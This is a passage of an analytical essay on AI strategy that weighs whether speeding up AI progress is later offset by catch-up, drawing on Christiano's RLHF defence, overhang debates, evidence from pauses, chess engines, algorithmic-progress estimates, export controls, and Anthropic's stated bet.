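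The net effect of acceleration can change sign because w, the value of late time relative to present time, falls as dangerous AI gets closer. Suppose, for illustration, that a year just before dangerous AI is worth ten 2023 years, and that a 2026 year is worth five. Then w was 10 in 2023, and acceleration broke even if a tenth of the lost time came back. By 2026 w is 2, and half has to come back. Once present time is as useful as any later time, w is 1, and acceleration does harm unless all the lost time comes back. Jack Clark's forecast about AI training its own successors suggests that this point may be close. The share of lost time that comes back probably falls too, because less time remains in which progress could run slower.

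Christiano wasn't confident about the effect of faster progress in 2023 either. He thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind and decide that really good safety work began only when researchers had systems in which they could study the risks. In that case, faster progress in 2023 was beneficial. But if catastrophically risky AI was very close, faster progress could be significantly harmful.

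A simple average of these possibilities would be a mistake, because a present year may reduce the risk much more if few years are left. Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to be near or far. If it is near, r is 0.1 and w is 1.5, so each year of acceleration loses 0.85 present years. If it is far, r is 0.6 and w is 4, so each year gains 1.4. The simple average is a small gain. But if a present year reduces the risk four times as much in the near case, the loss there counts as 3.4, and the average becomes a loss of one year.

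### The defence of human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that would score well. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Some people in the safety community later objected that it made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous AI closer.

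Christiano's reply, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), argues in part that RLHF sped up AI only slightly, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

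Another claim, the overhang offset, is that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt once they noticed. Slower growth in spending would likewise mean faster growth later, from a lower starting point. Christiano thought it significantly better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because developers would then have less room to multiply the budget suddenly. He expected these effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down by avoiding RLHF, which corresponds to r × w between a half and one.

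His overall verdict depends on the remaining claim, that RLHF research helped safety directly. He thought researchers could barely work on harder alignment problems before putting the basic solutions into practice.

The offset should be unusually large for RLHF. Christiano pointed out that the method is fairly obvious and quick to adopt, so a field that had neglected it would soon catch up. Avoiding it would therefore cause only a temporary delay, which means r is high. A chip factory takes years to build, so a late start can't quickly be made up, and starting early moves progress forward by time that mostly isn't regained later. A frontier lab develops methods and also pays for chips and data centres, and the defence of RLHF applies much better to the methods.

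In another comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Christiano estimated how much harm safety researchers do by speeding up AI as a side effect. He multiplied three guesses:

- Safety researchers make up 1 to 10 percent of all AI researchers.
- If they ignore side effects, they speed up AI a tenth as much as they would by trying to.
- A month of acceleration does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, because safety research is only one of the ways in which people prepare.

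The harm is then between 1 and 10 percent of the value of the safety work, and further corrections lowered his own estimate to about 1 percent. He thought many people in the safety community would use something closer to 100 percent instead of one tenth, which would raise the range to between 10 and 100 percent.

This estimate doesn't cover a lab deliberately making models more capable, which Christiano considered a far bigger issue. He thought OpenAI was probably making human extinction more likely. Although he was significantly uneasy about Anthropic's plan, its expected impact seemed good to him, partly because Anthropic accelerated AI much less. That reason has weakened a great deal since 2023, now that Anthropic's computing contracts are worth almost as much as OpenAI's.

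### ChatGPT, from dollars to weeks

Christiano defended RLHF in a post less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and commenters argued at length about how much the release mattered. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as investing about $10 billion in making AI more capable, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of this effect to RLHF, which he took to be the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

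Christiano answered that RLHF had improved OpenAI's models only modestly over the previous training method. He thought it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and had made it easy to try, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Since people would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, he thought it more reasonable to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

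Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot as evidence that RLHF was commercially important. One commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained the chatbot without RLHF, and Habryka thought it behaved too badly to be economically viable. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once they used the same units. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion of new investment was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. He estimated that such an increase would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment and saw some chance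 that ChatGPT had made racing much worse.

Neither of them had data linking investment to arrival dates, so their estimates in weeks are as much a matter of judgement as their dollar estimates were. Both estimates describe how much sooner AGI arrives, so they already account for any time regained. If r is 0.5 and AGI arrives four weeks sooner, then ChatGPT moved progress forward by eight weeks, and four of those weeks are regained later. Subtracting a recovery from the remaining four weeks would count it twice.

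### Conjecture's objections and the replies

Conjecture held that if AI has more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, speeding up public progress is obviously bad, though circumstances might still require it if the case were overwhelming. Its main objection to the overhang argument was that closing an overhang is itself a capability advance. It gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which users get a model to write out its reasoning step by step. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and labs then began training models to use it. Christiano disputed this history because he thought the technique caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it. He also thought that any delay had almost no effect on timelines.

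Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, didn't see the main objection as a rebuttal. In the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, he pointed out that Christiano was claiming that discovering capabilities has the benefit of removing an overhang. Everyone agreed that it also has a downside, but they disagreed about whether the benefit outweighs it.

Conjecture had also drawn a graph in which a small early push up an exponential curve brings lethal AI much closer. Shah replied that the push in the graph wasn't small, since it amounted to a third to a half of the time left until catastrophe. On an exponential curve, capability at time t is C(t) = C₀e^(kt). A discovery that advances the field by a time Δ changes this to C₀e^(k(t+Δ)), so every later milestone arrives Δ sooner.

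If capability doubles every year, for example, a 25 percent improvement is worth about four months. Ten years later, the absolute gap between the curves with and without the improvement is about a thousand times larger, but the improved curve still reaches any given level only about four months earlier. Conjecture answered that it had only wanted to illustrate compounding. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment that grows by 20 percent a year, the total will exceed $12 billion after ten years. Shah asked why anyone would measure the effect in dollars when the graph was about capabilities.

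Shah was right about the exponential, but a pure exponential doesn't support the overhang argument either. A year of acceleration brings the end point a full year closer, so r is zero and no value of w can make up for the loss. The same is true of any model in which the pace of progress depends only on current AI capability. Lost time is regained only if something other than AI capability also limits progress and changes on its own schedule, as chip prices do in Gloor's two phases.

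A researcher at OpenAI described two conditions for closing an overhang to be clearly good. It must be extremely likely that somebody will eventually close it, and closing it early must not lead to further advances. The second condition requires that impressive demonstrations don't lead anyone to spend more, that extra time with the better systems produces no new insights, and that the overhang isn't the only thing holding back AGI.

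In the researcher's ideal case, AGI is exactly X years away, and pressing a button completes X/2 years of research at once. All progress then stops for X/2 years before continuing as it would have. AGI still arrives on the original date, so r is 1, and pressing the button is good whenever w is above 1. Real acceleration is very different, because investors respond to what they see.

At first the researcher concluded that people who can't be certain of these conditions should not try to close the overhang. Shah objected that this seemed to rule out anything with a bad effect, however good its other effects. The researcher retreated to the weaker view that the benefit of closing an overhang is usually much smaller than the harm from the lost time, and that proposals to do so deserve extra scrutiny. Shah wanted reasons for that too, and complained about people who assert it flatly and then talk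 about burdens of proof.

The researcher's reason was that people who make AI more capable get money and prestige, which makes arguments for doing so tempting to believe. Shah predicted that many alignment researchers feel stronger pressures the other way, such as discomfort at contributing to something that could end humanity. That may well be true of them, but a frontier lab earns its revenue from capable models. The temptation is a good reason to check a lab's estimates of r and w carefully, though no one can infer the right estimates from it.

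### What a late year is worth

Christiano argued that w is high because people invest far more in safety, and research becomes much more useful, as the risks become immediate. He thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, even if the average difference was smaller. If w is 10, acceleration breaks even at r = 0.1. But w also has to cover other preparation, such as passing laws and building institutions, where there is less reason to expect a tenfold difference. Safety researchers also told Scott Alexander that they had a full workload, which counts against a very high w.

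Bostrom gives more detailed reasons to value time gained later. In what he calls Phase 1, AGI doesn't exist yet and safety researchers have to study weaker systems. Phase 2 begins when AGI exists and ends when developers deploy it at scale. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months of Phase 2, because researchers can test the real system and get its help. He then expects progress to stay fast until around a year in, fall back to roughly its Phase 1 pace for several years, and finally become very slow.

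On this account, w depends on exactly when the regained time falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent in Phase 1 and by 50 percent just after AGI arrives. The later year then reduces risk as much as 6.6 earlier ones, so w is 6.6 and acceleration breaks even at r = 0.15. If the regained time falls a couple of years after that, w drops back to about 1.

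In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to hurry through Phase 1 and then pause before deployment. Hurrying is better in his model because people die while they wait and because distant benefits count for less than near ones, not because it reduces risk. Safety progress from both phases adds up, and the decision-maker can choose any length of pause, so someone who cared only about reducing risk would keep Phase 1 at full length and take a long pause as well.

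Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives them longer expected lives unless the risk of killing everyone is above 97 percent. When safety improves over time, the best time to launch in his simplest model is when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400, and s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, s is about 0.105 and this threshold is 19 percent.

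Anyone who also counts future generations has much more to lose and would generally wait longer. Bostrom left that perspective for future work, and he stresses that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent.

Bostrom's plan also depends on someone being able to pause. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, but notes that any current lead is a small number of months. A lab that hurries through Phase 1 and then can't stop loses the early time without gaining the valuable time later. He also lists overhang among the dangers of a pause.

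Gan shows why the value of late time can rise less than the productivity of late research. What researchers learn early protects more models, although it may become less useful as models change. Gan compares starting dates for a twelve-month pause that moves research computing power to safety, so that safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. The best starting date stays the same even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff. Waiting is better only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge would also lose value. So w isn't necessarily 3 just because productivity triples.

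A bolder view is that late work will make early work almost irrelevant, except on alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses this as an objection to preparing now. Someone working on drug discovery today, for instance, makes a meaningful difference only until AI takes it over. By the same reasoning, people could leave most problems to superintelligence. Alignment, which would have taken up a large part of a lost year, is an exception because people can safely hand over their problems only to an AI that already pursues what they intend.

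The researcher Nate Soares holds that alignment research is serial, with steps that must follow one another over years, while many people can work on capabilities in parallel. In the extreme version, a late year with ten times as many researchers is worth no more than an early one. Then w is 1, and acceleration loses time whenever r is below 1. Christiano disagreed, and complained in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that Soares hadn't really presented any evidence or argument. The dispute may matter less if AI does the research. An AI that thinks at 30 times human speed could do 30 years of sequential thinking in a year, but people would need a way to know they could trust the results.

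Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, criticised the argument for hurrying towards the "endgame", the last stretch before AGI. That argument holds that safety work matters mainly in the endgame, and that an earlier endgame is more likely to go well because less spare hardware will make takeoff slower. Byrnes mainly rejected the first claim, and Soares confirmed that he did too.

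Byrnes also found the second step fragile, because it requires guessing which bottlenecks people will meet in building AGI and making it safe, and in what order. One defender of the argument had worried that a better understanding of the brain would make a late endgame faster. Byrnes replied that the defender could equally well have said that people need this understanding now, to make the endgame start sooner. He also thought the world already had far more hardware than AGI would need once somebody knew how to build it. If so, slower growth in computing power would return very little of the lost time. At r = 0.05, a late year would have to be worth 20 present ones.

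## Does delayed AI progress catch up?

Christiano guessed that AI progress later makes up half of a one-year delay, while Byrnes's doubts suggest that it makes up very little. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how progress changes after someone delays it or speeds it up.

### Two simple models

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman asks what would happen if a leading lab paused bigger training runs and later resumed them. In his catch-up model, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause and the lab jumps back to it afterwards. In his resume model, the lab continues from where it stopped at the old rate, so a one-year pause makes every later system a year late. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

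Both models can also describe a lab that speeds up progress. Suppose dangerous AI is due in 2032 and a lab pushes the whole field a year ahead in 2026. In the catch-up model, progress then slows until the underlying curve catches up, so dangerous AI still arrives in 2032 and the recovery share r is 1. In the resume model, it arrives in 2031 and r is 0.

Most of the evidence is about pauses, so it bears only indirectly on what happens when a lab speeds up. A lab coming out of a pause can buy chips that have already been made and use methods that others have already published. A lab that speeds up has to pay for things that don't exist yet, and its orders may get chip factories built sooner, which raises the underlying curve. Pauses also end, and Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute causes rapid progress later only if labs can catch up and the limit either suddenly disappears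 or is evaded. In a world where a particular lab never existed, there is no such moment when a limit stops holding labs back.

Still, the two questions are related. If paused technologies usually returned to their old curves, that would suggest progress depends heavily on elapsed time, and r would probably be well above zero. If they usually resumed where they stopped, the case for a large r would be weaker.

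### What a paused lab misses

Stein-Perlman gives several reasons to doubt full catch-up. Labs learn from experience, so a training run of 10^28 arithmetic operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Progress also brings in revenue, investment and talented staff, as in the loop Newman describes at OpenAI and Anthropic. AI tools speed up research, and people who use chatbots generate data for training the next ones. A lab that pauses misses some of these benefits. Stein-Perlman notes that frightening capabilities might lead companies or governments to hold AI back, but he thinks the feedback effects speed up progress on balance.

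The same feedbacks should make a lab's head start last longer, and could even make it grow. If a one-year push eventually makes dangerous AI arrive 14 months sooner, r is about −0.17, and the lab has lost more time than it first appeared to.

Delayed progress might catch up partly because labs without access to more compute would work harder on methods. Stein-Perlman doubts this, because he sees no reason for labs to be neglecting useful methods now. A reader replied that researchers who expect twice as much compute look for different improvements from researchers who expect no more. Those working under a limit might find fundamentally more efficient methods, some of which would also work well at larger scale once the limit was gone. Stein-Perlman said he would be surprised if such methods existed and labs weren't already looking for them, but neither he nor the reader had evidence from inside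 the labs.

### Other technologies after a pause

If catch-up were common, the history of technology should contain examples. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in a database of 135 technologies, mostly with cost and production figures, and in 21 case studies of technological records. He searched several hundred graphs for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. He counted a case only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery.

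Heninger found no good example of delayed progress catching up. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engines had kept improving, though jet engines became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause. Few people put much money into record-breaking cars, and Heninger suggests that somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

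Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, since progress paused and then returned fully to trend. But the technology itself caused the pause, because the next design needed three simultaneous changes to work. Heninger also considered the end of alcohol prohibition in the United States, because industry in general had improved between 1920 and 1933. He couldn't find comparable cost data, but people drank less after prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In the discussion under *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, he considered warships between the world wars. Something a bit like catch-up may have happened in the American navy, but not in the other great powers' navies, and he thought a navy's size depended mostly on the international situation.

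Only technologies that were held back from outside while their inputs kept improving can test the claim, and there are probably few of those among Heninger's several hundred graphs. His search does show that catch-up is at least not the norm, and he concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban.

His explanations matter more than the count, because only some of them apply to a lab that speeds up progress. One is that governments rarely lift bans completely. After scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, they replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and regulation remains tighter than it was before. This explains why pauses don't end in a jump, but it doesn't apply to a world without one particular lab. Heninger also points out that a ban dispels hype, which sends investors and students elsewhere, and that it reduces demand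 for the technology's inputs. Both points apply to labs. AI developers are major buyers of advanced chips, so if a leading lab had never existed, fewer people would have invested in improving those chips, and the backlog that the lab claims to have used up would have been smaller.

AI Impacts has also studied what happens after large advances in AI and other technologies, which is closer to the case of a lab speeding up progress. One of its researchers described this preliminary, unpublished work in a 2023 reply to Christiano. If progress follows an underlying trend, an unusually large advance should barely change when later milestones are expected, whereas if advances come at random times and add up, it brings every later milestone closer. In the data, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. Taken at face value, this means r is close to zero.

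The researcher warned that the data set was small and probably incomplete, and that nobody had done rigorous statistics on it. Most of the trends in it were also still growing exponentially, so it contained little information about fields that are running out of easy improvements. That is a serious gap, because such exhaustion is one of the main reasons to expect a slowdown. A small data set could also easily miss a real slowdown. If half of a one-year advance is lost over the next ten years, progress in those years runs at 95 percent of its usual speed.

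### Modern chess programs on old computers

Computer chess lets us measure how large a backlog can become when hardware gets ahead of methods. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. The experimenter ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish and slower versions of itself, and included older programs for calibration. He simulated old computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine in each game, and used old benchmarks to match each limit to a year's hardware.

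In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The modern chess program Stockfish needed only 68 million instructions per second to reach Kasparov's level, and an ordinary desktop processor from 1994 ran at 70 million. So with modern methods, a cheap computer could have matched the champion three years before a supercomputer did. At its largest, the overhang was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of between 100 and 1,000 in compute. The overhang was smaller on even older machines, because no program can do much with so little computing power.

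*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) ran the reverse comparison at Christiano's request. A 1990s program lost all 1,000 games against modern Stockfish, so the difference couldn't be measured. The experimenter then compared Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play equally well, which is a gain of about 1.5-fold a year. Good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster over the same period. He concluded that better methods explained 50 to 70 percent of the improvement.

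These experiments support the worry that somebody who finds good methods late could suddenly get much more out of existing machines. They can't show that a pause in chess programming would have ended in a jump, because nobody paused. Programmers also had 25 years of faster computers to test their ideas on, and they might not have found the same methods using machines from 1994. Stockfish is a conventional program, and a chess program based on a neural network did considerably worse on slow hardware. Today's AI models are neural networks too, and many wouldn't fit in an old computer's memory.

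### How fast better methods make up for missing chips

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI by how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, uses this measure to estimate how long a pause could hold if somebody ignored it. He starts from a 2024 estimate that the compute needed halves roughly every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In his scenario, a leading developer pauses while a rogue developer with a tenth as much compute keeps improving its methods.

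If the compute requirement halves every h months and the rogue has a fraction f of the leader's compute, the rogue catches up after h × log₂(1/f) months. A rogue with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.32 halvings, which take 2.2 years at 8 months each, 1.4 years at 5 months, and 3.9 years at 14 months. A rogue with a hundredth of the compute needs twice as long, or about 4.4 years at the central rate of 8 months.

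According to Tadepalli, the 2024 estimate came from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Newer estimates are mostly faster:

- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes estimates for two families of Meta's models. Compute needs fell fivefold a year for one and fourfold for the other, though the ranges ran as high as tenfold.
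- *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked at what it costs to run openly available models at a given level of performance. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it found a threefold improvement a year.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell. A weighted average gave 60-fold a year and the median gave 16-fold.
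- One of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, Anson Ho, now guesses at tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, in his 2026 article for Epoch AI.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a developer with a tenth of the compute to draw level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 estimate, halving every 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.9 years |
| 2024 estimate, halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
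| 2024 estimate, halving every 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 5-fold | 1.4 to 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

No single row is very reliable, because the estimates rely on few models and a few unusual ones can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a 244-million-fold improvement. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the estimate's author said he preferred the median because outliers affect it less. Ho also reports a criticism of his own 2024 work, which assumed that all labs have equally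 good methods at any given time. Correcting for this might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

The rate would probably change during a pause, too. Carlsmith expects it to fall if fewer people work on making AI more capable and have less compute for experiments, though AI that does research could push it up. He thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of holding a pause for at least a few years, partly by tightening its limits on compute as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, says that limits on compute would probably no longer be feasible if methods improved so much that a single consumer graphics chip was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

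Carlsmith's calculation estimates how long restraint lasts before a rogue draws level with a leader that has paused. When that happens, after 2.2 years, the most capable AI in the world is no better than it was when the pause began, so the whole field is 2.2 years late. The fast algorithmic progress that lets the rogue draw level is therefore not evidence of catch-up in Stein-Perlman's sense, and it doesn't support a high r.

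Real catch-up is more likely after the kind of pause that felipecalerof describes, which caps only the size of training runs. At the central rate, methods become ten times as efficient in 2.2 years, and once the cap is lifted, a lab could use all of that improvement in its next run. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, warns that lifting such a ban might lead to "extraordinarily fast progress". A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* thought progress might return to the old trend only gradually and partially.

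### Improvements that need large training runs

All these calculations assume that better methods help every developer equally, so that an improvement that halves the compute needed for a small training run also halves it for a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it is probably wrong.

They started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects gives a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They then trained networks of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at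 a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the training runs of 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data produced 88 percent of this gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help more in larger runs. With only 10^16 operations, the gain may have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that chips alone would bring in ten years.

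The extrapolation is very long, because their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the multipliers are sensitive to small errors in the slopes. They also did no experiments with training data, which may matter a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that improvements to training data since GPT-2 contributed more than improvements to models. But they call it naive to conclude that most AI progress between 2019 and 2024 was just better data engineering. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale, so it assumed that they don't.

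If Gundlach and colleagues are right, Carlsmith's rogue would need longer than 2.2 years, because it couldn't benefit fully from methods that work best in large runs. It would also have trouble discovering such methods, since they may look unimpressive in small experiments. A paused field would then find fewer of them and fall further behind where it would have been without the pause. By the same reasoning, a lab that trains very large models early may find these methods early and so speed up everyone who learns of them. The speedup would last unless later discoveries became correspondingly harder.

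Scale can also make the end of a pause more abrupt. Known methods become more valuable as soon as they are used in a much larger run, so a lab released from a limit would gain both from the extra compute and from using it better. This could make a pause on large runs riskier without raising r for a lab that speeds up. Better data may make scale less important. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its article without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

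### Chinese developers under export controls

US controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China are the closest thing to a live experiment of whether delayed developers catch up. Since 2022 they have restricted Chinese developers while others continued. In late 2026 the best openly released models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones. That might look like successful catch-up.

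A gap of that size could equally mean that restricted developers never gain on the leaders. Suppose they have a tenth of the leaders' compute and use equally good methods. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues. If methods also improve threefold a year, the leaders advance by a factor of about 12 every year, and a tenfold handicap puts the restricted developers 11 months behind. If methods improve tenfold a year, the gap is about seven months. In both cases, the gap stays constant as long as the handicap does. Only a gap that shrank while the compute handicap stayed the same would show catch-up.

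DeepSeek provides some evidence that delayed AI progress catches up. Within months, and with less training compute, it came close to OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Epoch AI finds this less mysterious if methods improve several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek trained on the outputs of stronger models. But a developer who can copy a leader, or who just knows that something is possible, has an advantage the leader lacks. If the whole frontier had moved more slowly, nobody would have been ahead to learn from. The frontier would therefore probably regain lost time more slowly than Chinese developers have caught up.

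The controls are also an imperfect test. The rules have changed several times, and Chinese developers may use chips that they bought earlier, rent abroad or obtain illegally, so it is unclear how much the controls have held them back. Scarcity may have made them work harder on efficiency, as Stein-Perlman's reader predicted for labs under a limit. Nobody knows how good Chinese models would now be without the controls.

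### A model in which pauses backfire

Maxime Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes how holding back methods could make takeoff faster. In the model, capability depends on spending, computation per dollar, and capability per unit of computation, which Riché calls software efficiency. Each starts with a fixed pool of possible improvement. Takeoff starts when total improvement reaches a set level and ends when all the pools are empty. Because that level is fixed, using more of one pool before takeoff leaves more in the others.

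The software pool matters most during takeoff, because it is the largest and AI researchers use it up fastest. More expensive training runs make this worse because they leave the lab with more chips to run copies of the finished system. Riché assumes that spending 100 times as much allows 10 times as many copies, and that 100 times as many copies do 10 times as much research. Under these assumptions, research speed rises with the fourth root of spending.

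Riché then tripled the rate at which the spending pool was used up before takeoff, and the maximum speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of compute-equivalent progress a year. Without the effect of extra copies, it rose only from 25.5 to 28. Riché chose several of the constants more or less arbitrarily, partly to make takeoff start near 2040, and says that only the relative increase is informative. Raising spending early made no difference to takeoff speed if spending would have reached its limit before takeoff anyway.

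The conclusion about pauses rests on an analogy with these results. A pause that mostly stops work on methods leaves more software improvements undiscovered. Takeoff then begins once spending and chips have compensated for the missing software progress, and by then there are more AI researchers to find those improvements.

This should worry people who want to pause research on methods, but it is at least as much of a problem for frontier labs. On short timelines, a lab that mainly spends more money makes takeoff come sooner and go faster, so it loses time now and more time later (r is negative). The model's results are better for labs that find more efficient methods without training larger models, which doesn't describe OpenAI or Anthropic well. One commenter thought the model underestimated the benefits of raising spending early, because the spending pool grows as factories produce more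 AI chips rather than staying fixed, so a lab that waits has more room for a sudden increase.

Riché spent 33 hours on the post and warns that it could be wrong in important ways. It also leaves out the safety research lost when takeoff starts earlier. The biggest problem for the question of catch-up is that the pools are fixed. Any improvement people don't make before takeoff is therefore left for AI researchers to make during it, so the model assumes catch-up and can't be evidence for it. Heninger's search suggests that other technologies rarely recover lost progress this way, though none of them could do research on itself.

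## How a careful lab is supposed to displace a careless one

A careful lab that takes over a rival's work can make it safer without speeding up AI, so displacement can help even if lost time is never regained. But if the rival does the work anyway, the world has two dangerous projects instead of one, and the careful lab has probably added to the risk.

### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic is the lab best known for this claim, but its founding statement, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), hardly makes it. The statement argues mainly that safety researchers need access to the largest models. Anthropic thought that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that proving large models dangerous would require working with them. It concluded that the field needed an organisation that could work with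 such models and also prioritise safety.

Anthropic admitted that this forced a difficult trade-off. Its research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

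Anthropic held Claude back to avoid accelerating AI. That is hard to combine with displacement, because a lab that doesn't sell its model takes no customers from other labs. The statement never claims that other labs would do less because Anthropic exists. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the statement, Matuschak complains that the statement doesn't discuss how the company's actions will affect other labs, or why those labs would pay attention to its published safety work.

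*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, makes the displacement claim much more directly. It calls the company's position "a calculated bet". It argues that if nobody is going to prevent powerful AI, labs that put safety first should be among the leaders, and that staying out would "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". It refers readers to the 2023 statement, which mostly defends something else. It also describes commercial success as central to the company's mission, because that success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

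Later in the constitution, Askell and colleagues write that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They describe Anthropic's strategy as a bet that taking part in AI development and trying to shape it is better than abstaining. This second bet is broader than the first, because taking part could be worthwhile even if no rival did any less, provided Anthropic's research and influence did enough good. The first bet, about not ceding ground, depends on somebody else occupying that ground.

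Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) paraphrases the bet as the view that safety-focused companies should lead rather than step aside. Leading is more ambitious than being at the frontier, and riskier because a leader can set the pace for everyone else.

Some critics think Anthropic has never properly defended any of this. In the discussion under *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, one commenter wrote that the company had rarely if ever justified speeding up a technology that it thinks has a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. The commenter wanted Anthropic to explain its decision to build a frontier lab, including the considerations for and against. Another participant had argued earlier that there were many reasons to think nobody can stop AI, and that Amodei might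 sincerely believe them. After reading the complaint, this participant largely conceded the point and doubted that any of the labs had explained themselves enough. The constitution has since stated the bet more plainly, but it doesn't say how likely the bet is to succeed.

### The steps of the argument

The full argument has four steps:

1. Powerful AI is coming whatever any one lab does.
2. Customers, capital, chips and skilled staff are limited, and only one lab can be first.
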